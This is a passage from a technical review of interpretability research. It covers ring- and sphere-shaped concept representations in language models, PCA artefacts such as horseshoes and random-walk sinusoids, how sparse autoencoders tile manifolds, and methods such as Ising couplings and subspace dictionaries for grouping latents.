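Storan and colleagues extended the derivation to other symmetries. When a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, the matrix's eigenvectors come from the group's irreducible representations, the building blocks that play the role of sines and cosines. For rotations of a twelve-point ring, these eigenvectors are the waves derived above.

The musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Its symmetries are transposition, which moves every chord up or down by the same interval, and inversion, which swaps major and minor. A matrix with exactly these symmetries accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in the real co-occurrence matrix, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The first two components place the chords on the circle of fifths, where C major is next to G major and far from C sharp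 major. The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the real ones. Like the months, the major chords have a twelve-step symmetry, but here the wave with five cycles comes first, because Bach's neighbouring chords are usually a fifth apart, not a semitone. The symmetry alone therefore doesn't determine the order around the ring.

In another example, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that large language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when prompted about closeness in the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found spherical harmonics, which are waves on a sphere. The three simplest correspond to the three coordinates of a point, so plotting them gives the sphere itself. The next five vary faster. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the first four components were mostly the simplest harmonics and the next four were mostly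 the faster-varying ones. Five of the seven models had this order.

These harmonics don't show that the sphere came from word counts. Storan and colleagues had no counts from the models' training text, so they used the similarities between activations and checked that these depend on the angle between two objects in the sky. Mathematically, any similarities that depend on this angle must produce harmonics, whatever their source. A model could also have learned the positions from tables of coordinates.

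The link to text depends on four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens. The first three components of their co-occurrence matrix matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 in Mistral. Storan and colleagues picked these four out of 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them was correlated with position in the sky, so some match was likely. However, only about one of the 24 would have passed their test by chance. The 17-million-word Wikipedia sample showed no such correlation. Simulations by Storan and colleagues suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of the right kind would match the positions as well as Mistral does. That amount is plausible for a model of Mistral's size, but the explanation remains a conjecture.

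### Distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues asked what the distance between two points on such a curve means. They describe a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates and the number of days separating them. They assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the representations is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$. For vectors $v$ and $v'$ of length 1,

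$$\|v - v'\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2,$$

so every small step on the curve is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives the same factor for any path. Distance along the curve therefore measures distance in the concept, even if the curve bends so much that straight-line distance doesn't.

They tested this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route between points through the links. The length of this route had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar for dates in an OpenAI text embedding model. The evidence was weaker for colours and their distance on the colour wheel.

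The years in GPT-2 small did not fit at first, because recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then measured distance by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released the model, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1909. They chose the scale after seeing the misfit, so it needs a test on other data. Karkada and colleagues found that the number of years between two dates, without the logarithm, worked well for Wikipedia text. The wider spacing of recent years in GPT-2 could come from its different training text, from the model, or from the sparse autoencoder that Modell and colleagues used to extract the years.

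The exponential kernel also breaks Modell and colleagues' assumption. It makes the squared distance between two nearby words proportional to the interval between them, not to its square. Halving the spacing then doubles the number of steps but shortens each step only by a factor of 1.41, so the total length grows without limit. The length stays finite if only the first few components are kept, because each is a smooth wave. This may be part of why Modell and colleagues usually had to project their data onto a few components before distances fitted. They doubted that the remaining components were mostly noise, and the faster waves could be some of the structure they saw there.

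### Sinusoids from any smooth sequence

PCA produces sinusoids from almost any sequence that changes gradually, even a meaningless one. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) applied PCA to a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The walk's projection onto each principal component was a cosine wave, and plotting two projections against each other gave a Lissajous figure. For long walks, component $k$ accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61 per cent for the first and 15 per cent for the second.

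In so many dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between two positions depends only on the number of steps between them. Years have the same symmetry, and as $\sigma$ grows, their predicted curve becomes exactly that of a random walk. Physicists find the same waves in regular lattices. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the principal components of any lattice with translation symmetry to its Fourier transform.

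Statisticians have long known the arch as the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied it in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives and found two horseshoes, one for each party. They reproduced the shape with a model in which legislators are evenly spaced on a line from left to right and similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in the kernel for years. In that model, the order along the horseshoe matches the legislators' order on the line, but the bend does not represent a second dimension of political opinion.

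Other artefacts are more misleading. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron has the same bell-shaped response, starting at slightly different times. PCA finds extra components that resemble the derivatives of this response, even though there is only one signal. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's work on such "phantom oscillations" and warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components.

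When points have an order and their similarity falls with separation, we should expect a plot to show the waves, the arch, the ripples, the Lissajous figures, and the concentration of variance in the first few components. Even the ratio between the first two pairs of components for a ring is not very informative, because it is below 4 for any $\sigma$ and already 3.7 at $\sigma$ = 1, so every slower decay gives nearly the same value.

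The order of the months around the circle carries information. In a random walk, each position starts from the previous one, so neighbours are bound to be similar. Word embeddings aren't built by starting the vector for March from the one for February, and PCA doesn't use the calendar order. Shuffled labels are therefore a suitable null model for the months. Activations from successive layers are more like a random walk, because each layer adds its output to the previous activation. A LessWrong post, *the purposeful drunkard*, argues that a random-walk shape in these activations means that one has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

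The ring's closure is also informative, since a random walk usually ends far from where it began. Which wave comes first can be informative too, as the circle of fifths shows. Departures from the predicted curve, such as the kinks at the world wars and the misplaced "May", can also be informative.

### Whether the circle is the model's own

One could argue that a geometry derived from text statistics describes the text and not the model. The ring appears in a matrix of co-occurrence counts, which involves no word prediction, and in very different systems trained for different tasks. Finding it in another language model would then reveal little about that model.

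On the other hand, nearly everything a language model learns comes from its training text, so that origin can't disqualify a representation. The representation matters if the model uses it, and editing Mistral's weekday and month circles did change its answers. Karkada and colleagues likewise treat the origin of the geometry and its use in the model's computations as separate lines of research.

The second position is more convincing, but the first limits what we can conclude from a ring. Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the model derived the structure of the year, because word counts alone would produce the same ring. Better evidence of the model's own contribution is behavior that the counts don't predict, such as Gemma-2-2B moving "May" back into place when the context makes its meaning clear.

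The match in shape also doesn't prove that language models get their ring from co-occurrence, since many smooth kernels produce the same circle. Karkada and colleagues edited the co-occurrence counts only for word embeddings. A direct test would train a language model on text in which months half a year apart tend to occur together, and check whether January and July end up in the same place. The test would also have to change how other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", are used.

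## A sparse autoencoder trained on a plain circle

Word counts can account for the ring of months, but they don't determine how many latents a dictionary places on it. To study that number separately, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on points from a circle of radius 1 in a plane, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. The autoencoders had 4, 8 or 24 ReLU latents and an L1 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the latents' values. In each case the decoder directions spread around the circle, and each latent fired on one arc. This is tiling, in which many latents cover one manifold (a curve or curved surface) and each fires on a small part of it. The total loss fell slightly as the number of latents grew, and levelled off only after dozens.

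### Why more latents lower the penalty

Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, so adding more latents only reduces the penalty. The point (1, 0) needs one latent with a value of 1, but (0.71, 0.71), halfway between two latents, needs both at 0.71, for a total of 1.41. With more latents, every point is close to one of them, which keeps the total close to 1.

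For $n$ evenly spaced directions, the gap between neighbours is $2\pi/n$. Take a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the middle of its gap, and let $a$ and $b$ be the values with which the two nearest latents reconstruct it. Along the line through the middle of the gap, each direction has a component of $\cos(\pi/n)$ and the point has a component of $\cos\varphi$, so $(a+b)\cos(\pi/n) = \cos\varphi$. Averaging the cost $a+b$ over the gap gives

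$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\frac{\cos\varphi}{\cos(\pi/n)}\,d\varphi = \frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

| Latents | Average cost | Share of the circle on which each fires | Cosine of neighbours | Phi of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 25% | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 8% | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The penalty can't fall below 1. With $n$ latents, it exceeds 1 by about $3.3/n^2$, so each doubling of the number of latents removes about three quarters of the remaining excess.

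The circle is the same in every row, but the relations between latents change with the size of the dictionary. Neighbouring latents look unrelated in the smallest dictionary and nearly identical in the largest. With 24 latents, two that are two places apart have a cosine of 0.87 but never fire together. The latents' positions are also arbitrary, because rotating all their directions by the same angle leaves the average loss unchanged. So although the circle is in the data, the number and positions of the latents on it depend on the dictionary.

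This calculation assumes an ideal encoder. A ReLU encoder can compute the right values exactly when there are four latents, where each value is the positive part of one coordinate, but it can only approximate the two-latent solution when there are eight or more.

The result also depends on the kind of sparsity. A penalty on the number of active latents would give no reason to tile an exactly reconstructed circle, because almost every point has two active latents in all three dictionaries. TopK with two active latents would not benefit from a fifth latent either. With only one active latent, tiling helps again, this time by reducing the reconstruction error from 18 per cent of the squared length with 4 latents to 5 per cent with 8 and 0.6 per cent with 24.

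### Dividing latents among concepts

A real dictionary has a limited number of latents, so each one used to lower the loss slightly on a circle is unavailable for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues described this trade-off with a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), in which a neural network divides its capacity among many separate parts of the data.

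They assume that every concept has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and that every latent serves one concept. Absorption breaks the second assumption, as they acknowledge. The total loss is then

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ is present, $n_i$ is its number of latents, $L_i$ is the loss on it, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. A discrete concept, which is either absent or present at strength 1, has a loss of 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one. If all concepts were discrete, the best dictionary would have one latent for each of the $N$ most frequent.

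Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and that a circle is present on one token in 100. Going from four latents to eight on the circle lowers the loss on those tokens from 0.127 to 0.105. If the four extra latents instead represented four new discrete concepts, each would lower the loss by 0.9 whenever its concept appeared. The circle is the better use of the four latents if every remaining concept appears less than once in about 16,500 tokens. Another 16 latents on the circle are worth adding only if the remaining concepts each appear less than once in about 290,000 tokens.

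There are probably many concepts that rare. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah noted that a dictionary with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about individual street intersections. He estimated that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had captured.

Even so, a circle can't use up most of a dictionary, because the benefit of each added latent shrinks too fast. In the same example, if the rarest concept with a latent appeared once in a billion tokens, the circle would have only about 200 latents. Surfaces with more dimensions are a greater risk, since covering them finely takes far more latents.

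The general model uses two exponents. Concept frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a large $\alpha$ means that most concepts are rare compared with the commonest. The loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ means that it keeps falling slowly as latents are added. If every concept is a manifold with the same $\beta$, the loss is lowest when one more latent would help each concept equally, which gives

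$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

When $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, these numbers fall slowly with rank, and the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, they fall so fast that the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets, and the number of concepts with at least one latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the most common concept gets about 30 per cent of the latents in a very large dictionary, and a dictionary ten times the size has latents for only 5.4 times as many concepts.

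One manifold is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common concept was a manifold and all others were discrete, with $\alpha$ = 0.5. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured 3 million concepts. The other latents, about 97 million, were on the manifold.

### Which regime real dictionaries are in

Michaud and colleagues leave this open, because nobody knows either exponent for a language model. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which their model doesn't allow. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to $\alpha$ because tiling would flatten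 the curve by replacing one common latent with many rarer ones. They also estimated $\alpha$ from the rate at which language models improve with size and got 0.07 or 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

To estimate $\beta$, they trained autoencoders on higher-dimensional hollow spheres. With six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was roughly 0.05. That is below all their estimates of $\alpha$ and would put real dictionaries in the bad regime.

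When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, however, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, which makes four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence against runaway tiling, because real features probably vary in strength, as the cones that Engels and colleagues described suggest.

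The objective alone does not explain why tiling stops. Doubling the length of an activation doubles its L1 penalty in every dictionary, so going from four latents to eight reduces the penalty by the same percentage at any length. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the L1 objective without an encoder, choosing the best latent values for each data point directly. One latent that points straight at a data point has a smaller penalty than two latents that combine to reach it, so splitting continues until every ray of data has its own latent, given enough latents. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on cross-shaped data, only four were active, one per arm. A filled-out circle has infinitely many rays, so with an ideal encoder the splitting would never be complete.

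A likely reason for the plateau is the ReLU encoder's fixed threshold. Suppose a latent should fire within 45 degrees of its direction, as in the dictionary with eight latents. At radius 1, this requires a threshold of 0.71 on the dot product. At radius 0.5, the dot product is at most 0.5, so the latent never fires. At radius 2, the latent fires within 69 degrees. Four latents with a threshold of zero avoid this problem because each fires within 90 degrees at every radius. Michaud and colleagues found the same plateau with JumpReLU, which also uses fixed thresholds. They did not report this test for TopK, which selects latents by comparing them with one another. If the threshold is the reason, the reassuring result may not carry over to TopK dictionaries.

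Fine tiling of a low-dimensional manifold should also produce many pairs of nearly parallel decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues didn't find many in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead, meaning it never fired in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. In a dictionary for InceptionV1, an image classifier, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent. The Gemma result is evidence against very fine tiling of circles, since a cosine of 0.97 between neighbours corresponds to about 26 latents on a circle. It is weak evidence about coarser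 tiling, or about surfaces with many dimensions, where there can be many latents without any being so close together.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence by measuring how quickly reconstruction improves with dictionary size. It used 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The rate of improvement varied between layers, and the dimension and curvature of a layer's activations predicted it better than the layer's depth did. The researchers also trained TopK autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in the rate of improvement, and curvature only 9 per cent. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained with the largest dictionary.

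In Michaud and colleagues' model, the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ sets the rate, so a rate that depends on geometry would be consistent with a dictionary that is tiling. But Zaher and colleagues measured the geometry of all of a layer's activations together. Layers with more complicated geometry may contain more concepts, or rarer ones, so we can't tell from this finding which exponent is smaller.

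### Concepts that an architecture misses

Besides limiting tiling, the encoder can affect which concepts a sparse autoencoder misses. Hindupur and colleagues tested this across architectures, using clusters of points to stand for concepts.

In the first test, the clusters lay in a plane at different distances from the origin. A flat boundary could separate an outer cluster from all the others, but not an inner one. ReLU and JumpReLU latents, which fire on one side of such a boundary, identified an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1. For an inner cluster, the best F1 score was at most 0.5. The latents fired on other clusters too, so clustering the points by their latent values merged three concepts into one. Co-activation in these dictionaries would have suggested a relation between concepts that came from the encoder.

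The second test used five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when its fixed number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other architectures used more latents for the clusters that needed them.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, which activates latents according to their distance from the input and makes their values add up to 1. It identified both the inner and the outer cluster perfectly. SpaDE has its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance. It also sometimes split one cluster between several groups of latents, so it doesn't remove the problem of many latents for one concept. The experiments covered only concepts that exclude one another, whereas many concepts in text can occur together.

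### Reading a cluster of similar latents

If twelve similar latents form a ring, they could represent twelve concepts or one continuous concept that the dictionary has cut into twelve pieces. The number of latents is informative only if it stays the same when the dictionary changes. If the seven weekdays vary only in strength, each is a ray, so an ideal dictionary would stop at seven latents, one for each day, in every training run. On a continuous ring, a larger dictionary would use more latents, and their positions could change from run to run. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which reports tiling in Llama 3.1 8B, gives this freedom in placing latents as one reason dictionaries trained on the same data differ.

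A stable number of latents is not conclusive either, because a four-latent solution for a circle can also be stable. If the raw activations fill the gaps between the latents' directions, the concept is probably continuous. The weekday activations that Gupta and colleagues studied mostly did not fill these gaps.

Another approach is to change the objective so that it no longer rewards tiling. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups latents into blocks and applies sparsity to whole blocks. One version penalizes the length of a block's vector of values. If a block has two perpendicular directions in the plane of the circle, that length is 1 at every point. This is the minimum that the ordinary penalty only approaches with many latents, so adding more blocks would not reduce the penalty.

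They tested this on sums of artificial circles, spheres and other shapes. Single blocks recovered the shapes with an average $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, depending on the version. A TopK autoencoder, which broke each shape into pieces, reached about 0.53. The researchers choose the block size, so a two-dimensional block does not prove that the model has a two-dimensional concept.

Fel and colleagues also applied the method to InceptionV1, where researchers had identified a family of neurons that detect curves at different orientations. They found that all of these neurons read from one continuous manifold of curves. Counting the detectors would have overstated the number of concepts, because the model has a single curve concept that varies with angle.

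## Curved structures and co-activation in Llama 3.1 8B

Most published dictionaries consist of single latents, so a curved structure in a language model is usually spread over several of them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities studied how this happens in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They also tried to use firing patterns alone to identify which latents belong to the same curve.

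Like Modell and colleagues, they assume that an activation is a sum of points, one from the manifold of each concept that is present:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of concept $i$, and $m_i$ is a point on it. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, one term might be a point near the cold end of a temperature curve, and another might be Tuesday's position on the ring of days. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a working assumption and do not claim that language models satisfy it.

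One number is enough to specify a point on a circle, but the circle takes up two dimensions of the activation space. A point on a sphere takes two numbers to specify, and the sphere takes up three dimensions. The number of dimensions a manifold takes up matters more here, because a dictionary needs at least that many directions to span it.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can cover a manifold:

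| Regime | Latents for the manifold | Latents that fire at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about as many as the dimensions it spans | the same small group everywhere |
| Shattering | many more | one or a few, different in each region |
| Dilution | many more, with overlapping regions | a subset that changes gradually along the manifold |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. In a shattered ring of days, each day has its own latent. In a diluted one, Tuesday might activate a latent for Tuesday, another for the first half of the week and a third for weekdays.

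Strict capture is hard because the latents of most sparse autoencoders cannot be negative. Two perpendicular latents span the plane of a circle around the origin, but they can exactly reconstruct only the quarter of it that lies between them, and they explain half of its variance. If the circle has a radius of 1 and is centred at (2, 2) instead, both latents are active at every point and can reconstruct all of it.

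Bhalla and colleagues proved that $k$ latents can capture a manifold under three conditions. The manifold must lie in a $k$-dimensional space, the latents' decoder directions must span exactly that space, and the absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a sphere. If the reconstruction error is also small, those $k$ latents alone reconstruct the manifold with about the same error.

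The proof covers an idealised procedure that picks decoder directions one at a time, whereas a trained encoder computes all its latents in a single pass. The condition on cosines also excludes tiling. Even seven evenly spaced directions in a plane are too close together to meet it, and a single pair of near-copies anywhere in the dictionary breaks it. The theorem therefore shows what a well-spread dictionary could do, but it doesn't establish what training produces.

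In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) give two reasons why training may not lead to capture. The first is that an L1 penalty can favor tiling. The second is a limit on the number of active latents. If a concept fills $d$ dimensions but only $k < d$ latents may fire for it, the number of directions needed for a relative error $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$. For a three-dimensional concept, halving the error takes about four times as many directions with one active latent, but only about 1.4 times as many with two.

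### Forty-eight shapes in 128 dimensions

To observe the regimes in data whose structure was known, Bhalla and colleagues made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed all 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points on four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once.

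For each shape, the researchers selected a few decoder directions that explained most of its variance, switched off all other latents, and measured how much of the shape's contribution the remaining latents could reconstruct. This score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, latents served several unrelated shapes, while with many more, redundant latents fired at every point, an effect called dilution.

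The best number of active latents is less certain than the overall pattern. The shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so an input with four shapes needs about ten latents, while a limit of four allows only one per shape. By a different measure, based on firing patterns, the shapes were separated most cleanly with roughly 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the estimate of ten better than four does.

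The benchmark is also much less crowded than a language model. Bhalla and colleagues say superposition begins when the manifolds together span more dimensions than the space has. The benchmark's 48 shapes span only 126 of its 128 dimensions, so they are not in superposition by this definition.

### Days, years and temperatures at layer 19

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that varied one concept, such as the temperature in "Today it's 50 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the layer 19 activation on the last token. Under PCA, the activations for days of the week formed a ring, those for years formed a helix, and those for colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it.

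They then tested whether these positions affect the output. For weekdays, they averaged the activations for each day and moved one prompt's activation in small steps from one day's average to the next. The prompt continued with "What day is it?", and the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday. Temperatures and colours gave similar results.

These edits show that the model uses the information, but they barely test whether the structure is curved. The path between two neighbouring averages is a straight line, and gradually blending two inputs could gradually blend the two answers whatever the shape around them. Wurgaft and colleagues test the ring better by comparing a curved path with a straight one across several days.

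Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 sparse autoencoders of five types on this layer: standard ones with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka. Each autoencoder had 32,768 or 65,536 latents and explained between 84 and 96 per cent of the variance. For each concept, they again added latents one at a time. On average across concepts and autoencoder types, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that the manifold spans. They concluded that real dictionaries are in the dilution regime.

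This test is weaker than for the artificial shapes, because nobody knows which part of a Llama activation represents only the weekday. The time of day also varies across the weekday prompts, and Gupta and colleagues found almost all the information about the hour outside the plane of the ring. Some of the extra latents may therefore represent differences between the prompts other than the weekday.

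The firing of individual latents is more direct evidence. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary for general readers, describes a latent for cold weather that fires at one end of the temperature curve and a latent for extreme heat that fires at the other. Other latents specialised in particular weekdays, and the boundaries between the regions where they fired depended on the type of autoencoder.

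For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that carry information about the decade and others that fire on years with the same last digit. Tokenisation probably explains the second kind. Llama 3.1 splits a four-digit year into its first three digits and its last, so the researchers took the activation from a token containing only the final digit. Tokenisation could also explain part of the helix.

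Individual latents matched poorly between dictionaries, but their values on the points of a single manifold were much more similar. Bhalla and colleagues take this to mean that the geometry is stable even though the latents are not. But some agreement is inevitable because every dictionary reconstructs most of the same activations.

### Ising couplings

If a curve is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find out which ones belong together. Raw co-activation is a poor guide, because two latents may fire together only because they share a topic. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to firing neurons. It records only whether each latent fires ($s_i = 1$) or is silent ($s_i = -1$), and gives every pattern of firing a probability:

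$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct dependence between latents $i$ and $j$, and is zero exactly when they are independent given the state of all the others. If latent $j$ starts to fire while the others stay fixed, the odds that latent $i$ fires change by a factor of $e^{4J_{ij}}$.

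Suppose a latent for cooking fires in 10 per cent of passages. Latents for "oven" and "garlic" each fire in half of those passages and in 1 per cent of the others, and within each group they fire independently of each other.

| Pair | Phi coefficient | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| cooking and "oven" | 0.62 | 1.15 |
| cooking and "garlic" | 0.62 | 1.15 |
| "oven" and "garlic" | 0.39 | 0 |

The correlation between "oven" and "garlic" is substantial, but the cooking latent explains all of it. Phi and coupling can also have opposite signs. If "oven" and "garlic" fire together in only 10 per cent of cooking passages instead of 25, and have an equally strong negative association in other passages, their phi is 0.12 but their coupling is −0.69.

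The signs of the couplings indicate the regime. They are mostly positive in capture, where the whole group fires together, and mostly negative in shattering, where one latent's firing largely rules out the others. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. Bhalla and colleagues summarise a group by the average sign over all its pairs. In the earlier dictionary with 24 latents on a circle, each latent overlaps with its two neighbours and never fires with the other 21. If the couplings follow this pattern, 24 of the 276 pairs are positive and 252 are negative, so the average sign is −0.83.

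Fitting the model amounts to predicting each latent's firing from all the other latents. The researchers then grouped strongly coupled latents, ignoring the sign of the coupling so that mutual exclusion also counted as a link. They used PCA to check whether each group's values varied mainly in a few dimensions. On the artificial data, these groups matched the true shapes even when the autoencoder was outside the capture regime.

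Couplings are harder to estimate in a language model because a dictionary with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, and most latents are rare. Two unrelated latents that each fire once in 10,000 tokens will fire together by chance about once in 100 million tokens. A sample of a few million tokens therefore cannot distinguish latents that exclude each other from unrelated ones, which makes shattering the harder regime to detect.

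Whether a coupling is direct also depends on which latents the dictionary contains. If the dictionary in the example had no latent for cooking, the coupling between "oven" and "garlic" would be 0.75 instead of 0. Absorption could have a similar effect, since it stops a general latent from firing in some of the cases where it should explain why two others fire.

### Five measures on nine latents

Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four simpler measures: cosine similarity of the decoder directions, the probability that one latent fires given that the other does, Pearson correlation of the latents' values, and pointwise mutual information. They used the labelled prompts to choose the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), then checked whether each measure was high for latents from the same manifold and low for latents from different manifolds.

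Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine similarity and Pearson correlation did not recover them. The researchers concluded that a latent's membership in a manifold depends on when it fires rather than on its decoder direction.

The comparison is too small to support such a general conclusion. Nine latents make 36 pairs, of which only nine are within a group, and the researchers judged the result from plots of the similarities. They also used labels to choose the latents, whereas the method is meant to find groups among tens of thousands of latents without labels. Conditional co-activation tends to favour very frequent latents, and this may not show in a small, hand-picked set.

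The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. The researchers pick the direction that explains the most variance, remove what it explains, and then pick the next. A latent that points in nearly the same direction as one already chosen explains little of the remaining variance, so this procedure tends to select latents with low cosine similarity to each other. Engels and colleagues, by contrast, found their rings by cosine similarity and not by co-activation. Which measure works probably depends on how finely a dictionary tiles the manifold.

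A simple conditional probability did about as well as the Ising model, so the result does not show that the Ising model is necessary. A larger test could use many labelled concepts, include all latents that respond to each, and compare the measures by how many true pairs they rank above false ones.

### A possible curve for scientific uncertainty

Bhalla and colleagues also applied the Ising method without labels to a BatchTopK dictionary with 32,768 latents, of which 64 are active on an average token. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, all of which they had already studied with labelled data. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which responds to uncertainty in scientific writing. Position within this group seems to reflect the amount of measurement error or imprecision.

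The evidence for this manifold is a plot of the group. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and this hypothesis still needs the tests they applied to temperature. They could write sentences that differ only in the size of a measurement error and check whether the raw activations form the same curve. They could then move an activation along the curve and check whether the model's output describes the measurement as more or less precise. Repeating the search on shuffled firing patterns would show how often it finds a smooth-looking group by chance.

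They regard this regrouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the firing patterns less clear. Goodfire is developing architectures designed to find manifolds directly.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi replaced single latents with groups, in a method they call SASA. For GPT-2 small, they used 4,096 groups of six directions each. The encoder computes six values for every group, which may be negative, and keeps the 20 groups whose vectors of values are longest. The method also includes a penalty that shrinks dimensions a group does not need. They compared SASA with three ordinary types of dictionary with the same total number of directions:

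| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in telling family members apart | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of a language model's explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families include weekdays, months, countries and colours. Groups thus reduce absorption, at a small cost in reconstruction and with somewhat less predictable firing.

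The result for families depends heavily on group size. With two directions per group instead of six, mean family absorption rose to 43.4 per cent, close to the best ordinary dictionary. That test scores a SASA group as one unit, so larger groups have an advantage. The first-letter result is more convincing because it scores individual directions in every dictionary. With groups of two, the first-letter mean was still only 13.9 per cent, compared with 25.3 for BatchTopK. The test of telling family members apart also favours groups. It uses up to six ordinary latents, chosen by how well they detect the whole family, so it may leave out a latent for Tuesday in favour of one that fires on every weekday.

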